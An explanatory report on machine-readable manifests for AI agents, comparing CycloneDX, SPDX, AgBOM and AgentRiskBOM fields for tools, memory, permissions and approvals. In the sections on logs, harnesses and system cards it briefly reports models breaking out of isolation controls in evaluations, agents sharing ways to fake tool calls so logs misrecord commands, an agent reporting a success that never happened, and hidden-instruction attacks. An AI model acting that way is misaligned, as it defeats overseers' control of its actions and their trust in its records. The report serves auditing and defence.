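# Machine-readable manifests for AI agents: declaring components, tools, memory and permissions

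## What an agent is made of and what a manifest records

A machine-readable manifest for an AI agent is a structured file that lists what the agent consists of and what it may do. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function or outside service that the model can call, such as a database query or an email sender. Software suppliers have for years written manifests for ordinary programs, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). Agents are harder to document because a list of components leaves out much of what a buyer or security team would want to know, such as which accounts the agent can access and when it has to stop and ask a person.

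### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who uses the company's agent, Claude Cowork, to claim back the costs of a business trip. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and then try again. This cycle of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting is called the agent loop, and it distinguishes an agent from a simple chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question.

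A language model only takes in text and puts out text, and an ordinary program runs the loop around it. That program assembles the text, passes it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a tool request, the program calls the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Before the model receives anything, the program gathers context such as the user's location, which it finds in memory, and the descriptions of a weather service and a spreadsheet tool. It adds these to the system prompt, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines as the block of instructions that sets the agent's identity and constraints. At this stage, the model has only a text description of each tool.

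Memory is information that the agent stores and reads back later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the conversation in the model's current context, stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Persistent memory makes an agent harder to check because a note it saved in March can change what it does in June, even if its code, model and tools stay the same.

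An agent also has credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to log in to other systems. These often give it more access than its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

The last part is the controls, which limit or record what the agent does. Anthropic's products, for instance, let a user set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user could let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

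Engineers increasingly call everything around the model the harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic, however, uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and the environment separately. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components, including separate ones for sandboxing (technical limits on what the agent's code can reach) and permissions (which actions within those limits need a person's consent). Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call its extension to other kinds of agent a hypothesis. Manifest designers therefore have no agreed list of parts to start from.

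### Same model, different risk

An agent's tools determine what it can do to the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-running tool with the right access tokens. The model is the same in each case. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the model determines an agent's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. An agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, but it can't transfer money.

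More agents now have tools that let them act. Stein collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

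Credentials and permissions change the risk in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives its procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, including the ability to approve payments. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the model. An inventory that listed only the model and software libraries would not distinguish this agent from one that could only read invoices.

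An agent's performance also depends on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the coding harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The difference is about one task versus six, and the test did not equalise computing effort, so the existence of a gap is better supported than its sixfold size. On another benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one.

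They also relay a safety result from OpenAI, whose models broke through isolation controls during internal security evaluations in July 2026. In an evaluation that OpenAI developed afterwards, the models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure from a single evaluation, but it is still a strong reason to record which harness a model ran in.

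### What makes a file machine-readable

Software can open a PDF, but it has to interpret the prose inside to learn anything from it. A machine-readable manifest puts each fact in a fixed place and a fixed form, so that a program can look it up. Here is an invented one for the expense agent, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "agent": "expense-filer", "version": "1.4",
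  "component": "pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0",
  "tool": "submit_expense", "approval": "required"
}
```

A file like this follows a schema, a separate document that specifies which fields the file must have and which values each field can take. The schema here might allow "approval" to be only "automatic", "required" or "blocked".

The third line holds a package URL, a standard identifier that gives a piece of software's source (here PyPI, the public repository for Python code), name and version. Any program that supports the standard can match it against a database of faulty software. The tool's name, "submit_expense", is a weaker identifier because it is a local label, and another company could give it to a tool that does something quite different.

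Validation automatically compares a file with its schema. A validator would reject the value "usually" in the approval field, but it would accept "required" even if the expense system took claims without approval, because it doesn't check the expense system. Real schemas have the same limit. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials for agents and reports that its files for 13 open-source agents all pass validation. This is good evidence that the fields suit several kinds of agents, but it doesn't show how those agents behave.

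### Where the SBOM came from

The software bill of materials (SBOM) was developed because companies did not know what was in the software they bought. In 2018 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought software makers and users together to work on the problem. NTIA pointed out in its launch notice that some products ship with out-of-date components that might never be updated. Friedman (2019), NTIA's cybersecurity director, compared an SBOM to the ingredients list on groceries in *Progress on Software Component Transparency*. A 2021 executive order on cybersecurity gave SBOMs official standing and directed NTIA to publish their minimum contents, which it did that July. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* quotes the order's definition of an SBOM as a formal record of the components used to build software and their supply-chain relationships.

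An SBOM is very useful for finding which of an organization's products contain a component that has just turned out to be faulty. The standard example is log4j, a small logging utility used inside a great many other programs, in which researchers found a flaw that let attackers take full control of a machine. According to NTIA (2022), enterprises with SBOMs quickly worked out whether they had log4j and where. NTIA had spent four years promoting SBOMs and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the search mostly involves matching an identifier against a list.

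A reader can rule out a flaw in an unlisted component only if the list is complete. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, a reader should be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect the product if the SBOM doesn't list that component. The SBOM must therefore also cover the components of components. If an SBOM's author leaves a gap, they should note whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it.

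This approach works because a conventional program's contents don't change between releases, and because faults are reported from outside, by name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* argues for extending it to the models, datasets, software and services in AI products. CISA accepts that AI systems may need extra fields but adds none. Knowing an agent's components is different from knowing its authority, meaning everything it is able and permitted to do with its tools, credentials and data.

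### Contents, permissions and observations

Dutta and Moharir give the example of a browser library. A dependency list can show that an agent includes the library, but not whether the agent may send an email outside the company without approval. A manifest needs separate fields for what a system *contains* and what it *may do*. The first goes out of date when a developer swaps a library, and the second when an administrator widens an access token, perhaps without changing the software.

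A manifest can also record what a system *has been seen to do*. CycloneDX, one of the two main bill-of-materials formats, allows something similar, since it can hold both the declared and the observed steps for building a product. Observations of a running agent are rarer in these files, and Dutta and Moharir deliberately leave execution logs out of their format. An observation covers only the period and the cases that somebody watched, so an agent that has never deleted a file may still be able to delete one.

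The word "may" is ambiguous because it can describe the agent's purpose or what it is actually able to do. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to do so. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. "Installs patches" accurately describes this agent's job but omits its authority to delete logs.

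### Declarations, enforced limits and logs

The manifest entry "expense claims require approval" is, on its own, a declaration, meaning that somebody wrote it down. An enforced limit is a mechanism that blocks a submission until a person approves it, whatever the model outputs. A log records, as events happen, which submissions went through and who approved them. A file can describe all three in nearly the same words, and a reader who can't tell which one an entry refers to doesn't know how much to rely on it.

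Instructions to the model cause the most confusion because they can be mistaken for enforced limits. In Anthropic's account of the expense agent, the harness might include a rule that Claude must never submit expenses without the user's confirmation. If that rule is a sentence in the system prompt, the model will probably follow it. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context the model reads and argue that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Enforced limits also fail in different ways. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files it has been working on if its permissions allow it, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. A manifest with a single "security" field would not distinguish the sandbox from the permissions and approval rules.

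Logs come closer to the facts, but they have weaknesses too. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. Long reasoning chains also produce huge, repetitive logs that reviewers struggle to search. Agents can interfere with the record as well. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The investigators found agents sharing techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale, and they did not establish that any agent had altered earlier entries. A log is better evidence when the agent cannot write to it, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating agents and denying them write access to logs.

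### What an audit needs

In an audit, someone who did not build the agent checks whether the statements about it are true. The auditor might work for a buyer, a regulator or a hired firm. For the expense agent, the auditor could start from the approval entry and search the expense system's own records for claims with no approver. The auditor could then submit a test claim without approval to see whether anything stops it. Gertler and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison between the declaration, the log and what the auditor can observe independently. It requires the agent to have controls and records to examine. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes an agent without these, which reports a success that never happened and has nothing in place to verify it.

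A signature on the manifest saves the auditor little of this work, because it only gives assurance of who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters that call for other methods, such as scanning the finished software for components missing from the SBOM.

Dutta and Moharir argue that many dangerous changes to an agent show up in its configuration before they cause an incident, so reviewers with a structured record can catch them in time. Gertler and colleagues also want such a record, but they warn that a system's description of itself is only as reliable as the system, since an agent able to switch off an approval could also leave that change out of the record. Whether manifests can support an audit depends on how far careful design can solve this problem. Manifests would have to record an agent's tools, memory and controls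 in enough detail to test, and an outsider would need evidence independent of the agent to test them against.

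## What bills of materials and model cards say about a model

The model has been documented for longer than any other part of an agent. Developers were writing structured descriptions of models and datasets years before they connected models to email or payment systems. The main bill-of-materials formats have since turned many of those descriptions into searchable fields. These fields work reasonably well for a model that a company downloads and runs itself, but poorly for a hosted one. Authors have to improvise to make them cover an agent's tools and permissions.

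### From prose to fields

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, training and evaluation data, measured performance and ethical risks. Mitchell and her colleagues worried that a single accuracy figure could hide poor results for some people, so they asked developers to report performance separately for different groups and conditions. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, breaks down error rates by age and gender.

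The equivalent for data came slightly earlier, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it performs. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, such as why they made it, how they collected it and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues wanted these questions answered by hand, not by software, because they hoped this would make creators think harder about what they had collected.

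Someone choosing a single model can learn a lot from a prose card. But if a company runs forty models and hears that a public dataset contained stolen medical records, somebody has to read all forty cards to find out which models trained on it. A program can do that search if the models have bills of materials and the suppliers recorded the dataset's identifier in them.

CycloneDX, a format from the software security foundation OWASP, added support for AI models in version 1.5, released in June 2023. Its model card fields come fairly directly from the 2019 proposal. The CycloneDX project derived them from the Model Card Toolkit, the TensorFlow project's software for producing such cards at Google, and added parts of another open-source tool, VerifyML. Version 1.7 was released in October 2025. The project expected it to become the second edition of an international standard, ECMA-424, and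 Ecma International published *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) that December.

### A model in CycloneDX

CycloneDX lists a model as a component, in the same list as the software libraries. The entry has the usual fields for a name, version, supplier and licence, and its type is "machine-learning-model", one of 13 types that CycloneDX defines. What sets it apart is an extra object called the model card. Here is an invented file for a model that reads receipts for the expense agent:

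```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "receipt-reader",
      "version": "2.0",
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text extraction",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "receipts-2025" }],
          "inputs": [{ "format": "image" }],
          "outputs": [{ "format": "string" }]
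        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [{
            "type": "accuracy",
            "value": "0.94",
            "slice": "handwritten receipts"
          }]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Often misreads faded thermal paper"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "receipts-2025",
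      "name": "Scanned receipts, 2025",
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "modelParameters" part covers the model's task, its architecture, how it was trained, its datasets, and the formats of its inputs and outputs. Despite the name, it does not contain the model's weights, the learned numbers that engineers usually call parameters. The dataset line here refers to the second component, so several models in one file can share a single description of the data.

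Performance metrics come next. Each has a type and a value, and may also have a confidence interval and a "slice", which names the subset of cases the figure covers. The slice is all that remains of Mitchell and colleagues' request for separate results by group. A reader who finds no slice should assume that the figure covers all the test data.

The "considerations" part holds the intended users, use cases, technical limitations, performance trade-offs and ethical risks, almost all as free text. A fairness assessment, for example, has four text fields for the group at risk, the benefits to it, the harms to it and any mitigation. The exception is energy use, which CycloneDX breaks down by activity, such as training, and records as a number in a fixed unit. The accuracy value is a string, so a validator would accept "0.94", "94%" or "good". A program can therefore compare two models' training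 energy more reliably than their accuracy.

CycloneDX lists training and evaluation datasets together, with the free-text description as the suggested place to explain which is which. The invented file doesn't show whether "receipts-2025" was used to train the receipt reader, test it or both. If it was used for both, the 94% probably overstates how well the model reads new receipts.

Few companies train a model from scratch. For those that adapt an existing one, CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field, where a supplier can list the component's ancestors and the changes made since. When researchers report a flaw in a base model, a buyer could use this field to find the adapted versions.

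### The SPDX AI and Dataset profiles

SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format, covers much of the same ground. SPDX (2024) divides version 3.0.1 into nine profiles, which are sets of fields for particular subjects, and makes only the Core profile mandatory. The AI profile adds a type of entry called AIPackage, which can describe either a trained model or a whole AI application. The Dataset profile adds one for data. The two formats place the contents of a model card as follows:

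| Subject | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Lists of users and use cases, in free text | Free text on the domains where the model should work |
| Training data | List of datasets | Links to dataset entries, and one free text about training |
| Performance | Type, value, slice and confidence interval | Name and value, with an optional decision threshold |
| Known limits | Any number of free texts | One free text |
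| Sensitive personal data | Free text in the dataset's description | Yes, no or no assertion |
| Safety risk | Free text on ethical risks | Serious, high, medium or low |

For the receipt reader, some of the AI-specific lines in SPDX would look like this:

```json
"ai_typeOfModel": ["supervised"],
"ai_limitation": "Often misreads faded thermal paper",
"ai_metric": [{
  "type": "DictionaryEntry",
  "key": "accuracy",
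  "value": "0.94"
}]
```

All 15 fields that the AI profile adds are optional. The mandatory fields, such as the supplier, version, release time and download location, are inherited from ordinary software. The profile also requires two links to licence information, one for the licence the developer declared and one for the licence the file's author concluded applies. A supplier can therefore publish a conforming file that leaves out the model's training, performance and limits.

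Even the mandatory fields are easy to miss. The SPDX AI Working Group's home page has a minimal example, for a sentiment classifier, that leaves out two of them, the supplier and the release time. A developer who copied the example would produce a file that does not meet the requirements of SPDX 3.0.1.

The four levels of the safety risk field come from the EU's method for assessing general product safety, and SPDX warns that they differ from the categories of the EU's AI Act. A system marked "high", the second-highest level, is therefore not necessarily high-risk under the Act.

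The Dataset profile is stricter than the AI profile, and it turns several datasheet questions into fixed choices. An author must select at least one data type, such as text, image or sensor data. Confidentiality has four levels, from "clear" for data that anyone may distribute to "red" for data that only named recipients may see. Availability has five values, including direct download and access after registration. None of the five describes a dataset that its owner won't release, which is usual for a commercial model's training data. The collection method, known biases and intended use remain free text.

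### Autonomy as yes or no

The SPDX field that looks most relevant to an agent is autonomyType. An AIPackage can have only one of its three possible values, "yes", "no" or "noAssertion".

The expense agent shows how little this field can express. It reads receipts and looks up the expense policy by itself, but it needs a person's approval before it submits a claim. In SPDX's one-line summary, the field records whether the system can take a decision or action without human involvement. By that definition the answer is "yes", because the agent chooses expense categories alone. The longer description beneath it reserves "yes" for a fully automated system and assigns "no" when a human is involved in any of the decisions, which would make the answer "no". Two careful authors could describe the same agent in opposite ways, and both could defend their choice from the specification.

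The longer description is probably safer to follow because it defines each value. Under that description, "no" would apply both to an agent that asks before every action and to one that asks only before closing an account. An auditor needs to know which actions require approval, who gives it and what happens if nobody responds, but a single value for the whole system can't record any of this.

### What version 3.1 changes

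SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing on 26 January 2026 and warned that it might still change or withdraw some features. The draft extends the format to safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations. Bennet writes in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that it also updates the AI and Dataset profiles and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for those two profiles, says the improvements include more consistent field names, better examples and extra information for regulation and provenance.

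A colleague gave the talk *What's new in SPDX 3.1* in Bennet's place. The speaker called the fields of the existing profiles stable and described the work on them as mostly clean-up. Neither the slides nor the talk mentions a finer-grained autonomy field. Bennet plans to include security for agentic AI and a profile for threats and controls, both still unfinished, in a second release candidate. The new service profile may matter sooner, because many of an agent's tools are remote services. The speaker also relayed complaints about the quality of SPDX's documentation and agreed with them.

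By 9 September 2026, SPDX's *News & Announcements* had listed neither a second release candidate nor a final release of version 3.1. A draft at ISO (2026) would update the international standard to version 3.0. Buyers who base contracts on that standard would then get the three-valued autonomy field but none of the additions in 3.1.

### How one file points to another

A model's supplier, a dataset's publisher and an agent's developer are often different organisations, so none of them can write the whole record alone. Both formats let each organisation describe its own part and link to the others.

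In CycloneDX, the identifier "bom-ref" connects entries within one file, such as the receipt reader and its dataset. To link to an entry in someone else's file, an author uses a BOM-Link, which combines that file's serial number, its version and the entry's own identifier. Because the link includes the version, it still leads to version 1 if the dataset's publisher later corrects an error and issues version 2, and a program has to look for newer versions itself. CycloneDX also recommends a new serial number for every file that a tool generates, even if the contents haven't changed. A publisher that regenerates its file every night could leave other people's links pointing to an old file.

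SPDX identifies every entry with a web-style address and stores each connection between entries as a separate entry with a type. With the types "trainedOn" and "testedOn", an author can link the receipt reader to one dataset for training and another for testing, a distinction that the CycloneDX list leaves unclear. The talk *What's new in SPDX 3.1* describes the format as a language for building a database of such connections, from which a company exports only the part that a customer needs.

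Some SPDX vocabulary is misleading for anyone looking for AI agents. SPDX uses "Agent" for whoever supplied or created something, such as a company. Its Build profile has a "usesTool" relationship that links a software build to a build tool, such as a compiler. Searching SPDX files for agents and their tools by name would mostly find suppliers and build tools.

A link from a model's file to a dataset's file shows only that whoever wrote the first file referred to the second. It doesn't prove that the model trained on that dataset. A signed record generated during training would be better evidence.

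### Hosted models, vague limits and undisclosed data

The strongest identifier for a file is its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A company that downloads a model can compute the hash of the model's weights and compare it with the one in the manifest. If the two match, the company has the model the supplier described.

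Customers of a hosted model can't verify its weights because they never receive them. The provider controls the model's name and version, so it could replace the model without changing either, and the customer's manifest would still look correct. Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX solves this. SPDX requires a download location, even though customers can't download a hosted model, and makes the integrity check optional. CycloneDX accepts any text of up to 1,024 characters as the version, so "latest" is valid even though it doesn't identify a specific version. A buyer can ask for a dated version that the provider contractually promises not to alter, but the manifest can't be used to verify that the provider keeps this promise.

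Software can retrieve a model's stated limits but cannot interpret them dependably. One supplier might write "Often misreads faded thermal paper" and another "Reduced accuracy on low-contrast input", and both could be describing the same weakness. A language model could flag the two as a possible match, but someone would have to check it. According to SPDX, its limitation field is also not guaranteed to be exhaustive. An empty field is even harder to interpret, because the supplier may have tested thoroughly and found nothing or may never have tested at all.

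Training data is the largest gap for commercial models. Both formats have room for detailed information about it, but neither requires any. CISA asks for a distinction between unknown and withheld information, which SPDX's "no assertion" value can blur. For licences, SPDX defines the value to mean that the author looked for the answer and didn't find it, never looked, or deliberately gave no information. CycloneDX does better for inventories, because an author can declare how complete a list of components, dependencies or vulnerabilities is, but not a list of limitations.

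The formats could handle such claims better by treating them as CycloneDX treats licences. It separates the licence a developer declared, the licence someone concluded after analysis, and the licences observed in the code as evidence. Neither the model card nor the AI profile makes the same distinction for limits or autonomy. CycloneDX 1.7 does let an author attach a citation to a field, naming the person, organisation or process that supplied the information. This helps an auditor tell a developer's own accuracy figure from an outside laboratory's, but only if the author fills it in.

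### System cards

The system cards that AI laboratories publish with new models are much more detailed than the model card fields in CycloneDX and SPDX. They often run to more than a hundred pages and describe how a model behaves when it has tools, which the fields barely cover.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), an older example of the genre, reports a test of whether attackers could hijack the model by hiding instructions in the material it read while operating a computer. The model resisted 71% of the attacks by itself and 89% with additional safeguards. These results are more useful for assessing an agent than a general accuracy score, because the agent will probably face this kind of attack.

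Those results are hard to express as CycloneDX metrics, which leave less room than prose to explain the test. An author could enter 0.89 as the value and "with safeguards" as the slice, but a slice is a subset of the test cases, and the safeguards are part of the system. A second laboratory would have its own attacks, scoring and name for the measure, so a program could compare the two numbers, but the comparison would mean very little.

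A system card's main weakness for a buyer is that it describes the laboratory's set-up. A company that uses the same model in its own harness may have weaker safeguards, or tools that the laboratory didn't test. The card also has no fixed fields where a buyer could look up details such as whether the tests covered persistent memory.

It makes sense to use both. A CycloneDX file can include an external reference to the system card, along with the document's hash, so that readers can check that they have the same edition as the manifest's author. The manifest then identifies the model, but someone still has to read the card for the detail.

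### Fields that an agent's developer can borrow

CycloneDX 1.7 has no entry for an agent's tool, but many tools are outside services, and it has had entries for those for years. A service entry can give the provider, the network addresses, whether the service requires a login and whether using it crosses a trust boundary, meaning the border between systems that different parties control or trust to different degrees. It can also list the data that flows in each direction, with the sensitivity, source and destination. The expense system might appear like this:

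```json
{
  "name": "expense-system",
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
  "data": [{
    "flow": "inbound",
    "classification": "financial"
  }],
  "properties": [{
    "name": "acme:approval",
    "value": "required"
  }]
}
```

The flow is "inbound" because CycloneDX defines direction relative to the service, and the claims go into the expense system. With entries like this, a security team could search for every agent that sends financial data across a trust boundary, which a list of software libraries would not allow.

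The entry contains much less information about the agent's authority. "Authenticated" means only that the service requires a login. The line would be the same whether the expense agent logged in with an account that can submit one employee's claims or one that can approve everybody's. CycloneDX can list the access token as a cryptographic asset, with its state, expiry date and means of protection, but it defines no field there for what the token allows its holder to do.

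With some effort, a bill of materials can also describe other parts of an agent. A developer could list the system prompt as a file and include its hash, which would reveal any later change to the prompt without publishing its text. A memory store could appear as a service with data flowing both ways, and the data governance fields could name the people responsible for it. The bill of materials would still not show how long the agent keeps a note or who can alter it. In SPDX 3.0.1, much of this would go in informationAboutApplication, a single free-text field whose suggested uses include describing the outside services that work with a model.

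Everything else goes in properties, which are pairs of a name and a value that the author makes up, such as the approval rule in the example. A company can use them to record something new without waiting years for a standards body, and its own software can act on them consistently. Properties are harder to use between companies, because a program can read two suppliers' properties but has no rule for deciding whether they mean the same thing. For example, the invented supplier Acme writes "acme:approval" with the value "required", while a second supplier might write "human-review" with the value "always".

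CycloneDX keeps a public list of property names to encourage agreement, but registration is voluntary. The format also allows the same name to appear twice with different values, so a file could list approval as both "required" and "automatic" and still pass validation. A buyer who depends on such a property has to ask the supplier what it means, at least until version 2.0 adds defined fields for an agent's permitted tools and approvals. CycloneDX has announced that version for autumn 2026.

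## Adding tools, memory, permissions and approvals

Several groups have proposed defined fields to replace the properties that developers now invent for an agent's permissions and approval rules. The proposals' names are easy to confuse. AgBOM is mainly an inventory of an agent's parts, while AgentRiskBOM describes what the agent may do with them. ABOM relies on hashes of the prompts and tools that shape the agent's behaviour, and ASBOM covers a single add-on. CycloneDX is also preparing its own fields for version 2.0. The proposals cover tools fairly well and permissions unevenly, and most can record little about memory.

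### AgBOM and its update triggers

OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, part of its Agent Observability Standard, defines six kinds of entry: packages, models, capabilities, knowledge, memory and tools. Knowledge means the sources an agent can search, such as a folder of company policies. Capabilities include the agent's Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and the other agents it has discovered. MCP is an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools.

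A tool's entry includes details such as its name, its description and the address where the agent calls it. An AgBOM for the expense agent would list "submit_expense" and the address of the expense system. It would have no defined field for the system prompt, the account the agent logs in with, what that account is allowed to do or the rule that a person must approve each claim.

An ordinary SBOM changes when the supplier releases a new version. OWASP wants an AgBOM to change whenever a tool, model, memory store, knowledge source, MCP server or other agent appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. This suits agents that pick up new tools while they run. However, the triggers are based on the AgBOM's list of entries, so they have the same gap in covering permissions. If an administrator gave the expense agent's account the right to approve claims as well as submit them, the agent would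 have the same tools at the same addresses, and nothing on OWASP's list would clearly require an update.

### A draft that fails validation

OWASP argues that good bill-of-materials standards already exist, so AgBOM should extend them. It names CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID (a format for labelling installed software). Only CycloneDX has a working draft so far, and OWASP is asking for help with the other two.

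That draft, OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, consists mainly of an example file for a finance agent with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The file gives its format as CycloneDX 1.6, but a validator would reject it for two reasons. It gives the agent the type "service" and the two tools the type "tool", and neither is among the 13 component types in CycloneDX 1.6. It also ends with a field called "signatures", but the schema defines only "signature" and doesn't allow top-level fields it doesn't define.

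OWASP marks the page as unfinished, and the errors are easy to fix. The agent could be listed as an "application", and the web search could move to CycloneDX's separate list of services. But the main reason to extend CycloneDX is that existing software can read the result, and that software would reject this file.

Even a repaired file would keep most of what is specific to the agent in properties. The web search has a "scope" of "read-only" and the interpreter has "sandbox" set to "true", but only software built to recognize these names can use this information. The model is also a property, so a security team that searched its files for components of type "machine-learning-model" would miss it. The property "memoryLimitMB" appears twice. It almost certainly means working memory for the Python interpreter, but for the agent, where it follows the name of a database service, it could equally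 mean the space for stored notes.

The draft also has a "compliance" property set to "SOC2, GDPR", with no supporting evidence. CycloneDX 1.6 already has a better place for such claims, called declarations. There, an author can attach evidence and counter-evidence to a claim, and record who assessed it and whether the assessor came from outside the organisation.

Developers who reuse CycloneDX fields for permissions can also misuse the standard "scope" field, which every component has and whose values are "required", "optional" and "excluded". Under the CycloneDX instructions, a component that is on the machine counts as "required" even when the configuration prohibits anyone from calling it, so marking an installed tool "excluded" because an administrator has blocked it would be incorrect.

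### The ten layers of AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir start with an agent's authority. For its software and training data, their file links to existing bills of materials. They group the file's fields into ten layers. The right-hand column shows what an author might enter for the expense agent.

| Layer | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment | Finance department, live system |
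| Model | Provider, version, hosting, link to the model's own file | Hosted model with a dated version |
| Prompt and policy | Hashes of prompts, control of changes to them | Hash of the system prompt |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier | "submit_expense" changes financial records |
| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention, logging of lookups | Notes on past trips, kept for 90 days |
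| Orchestration | Step limit, sandboxing, access to code, browser and network | Cannot run code |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approval gates, emergency stop | A person approves every claim |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust between agents | None |
| Audit | Which events the system logs | Logs approvals but not memory writes |
| Provenance | Origin and date of the file, signature | Generated with version 1.4 |

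These fields let a reviewer check things that an AgBOM doesn't cover, such as what the agent can do without a person and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Authors can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another file. There is no option for "withheld", although CISA wants SBOM authors to say when they are withholding something.

A program uses the file to calculate a risk score out of 100. The score depends on the agent's autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, how long its memory lasts and how weak its governance is. Missing logs, uncontrolled prompt changes and overly broad credentials count as weak governance.

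### How much the AgentRiskBOM evaluation proves

Dutta and Moharir wrote files for 13 documented open-source agents, including AutoGPT, Aider and CrewAI. Some write code, some search documents before they answer, and some are teams of agents.

One comparison of formats lists 16 items a bill of materials might cover and gives each format 1 point for full coverage, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, with full coverage of 13 items, partial coverage of software dependencies and model metadata, and no coverage of dataset provenance. An SBOM scored 1.0, an AI-BOM 1.5 and an ML-BOM, which the comparison treats as a separate class, 2.0.

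The totals depend heavily on which items are on the list, and Dutta and Moharir chose them. Every rival scores zero on 13 of the 16 items. A list with more items about training data or licences would have produced a much smaller lead. Two of the items, a "forensic readiness" score and a comparison of versions with its effect on risk, are results that their own software calculates from a file.

Some of the zeros are also too harsh. AI-BOMs score zero for autonomy, although SPDX has a yes-or-no autonomy field, which surely deserves half a point. ML-BOMs score zero for software dependencies, but a CycloneDX file lists models and software libraries together. Higher scores here would narrow the gap but not close it, because neither SPDX 3.0.1 nor CycloneDX 1.7 has a defined field for approvals.

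The second comparison used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as memory leakage and missing approval. For each category, Dutta and Moharir decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. For memory leakage, these were the type of memory, the retention policy, a log of writes and access control. They then checked which formats had those fields. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, an AI-BOM 20.9% and an SBOM 10.5%. Since the same people chose the required fields and designed the format, a perfect score was close to guaranteed. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether a live attack would succeed.

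In the third test, which concerned drift, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each agent's file, 33 in all. They added tools, widened permissions, raised autonomy, extended memory, switched off logging, removed approvals or changed the model's provider. Their program compared the old and new files, and found and correctly classified all 33 changes.

All 33 changes were made to the declaration, not to a running agent. Finding a changed value in a structured file is easy, and the test provides little evidence about detecting drift in a live system. If an administrator gave the expense agent's account more permissions without updating the file, the program would compare two identical files and report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations. The comparison is still useful for a company that generates the file from the agent's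 actual configuration, because reviewers would get a warning when a new release removes an approval. They would also need to know how often harmless edits set off the same warning, which the test didn't measure.

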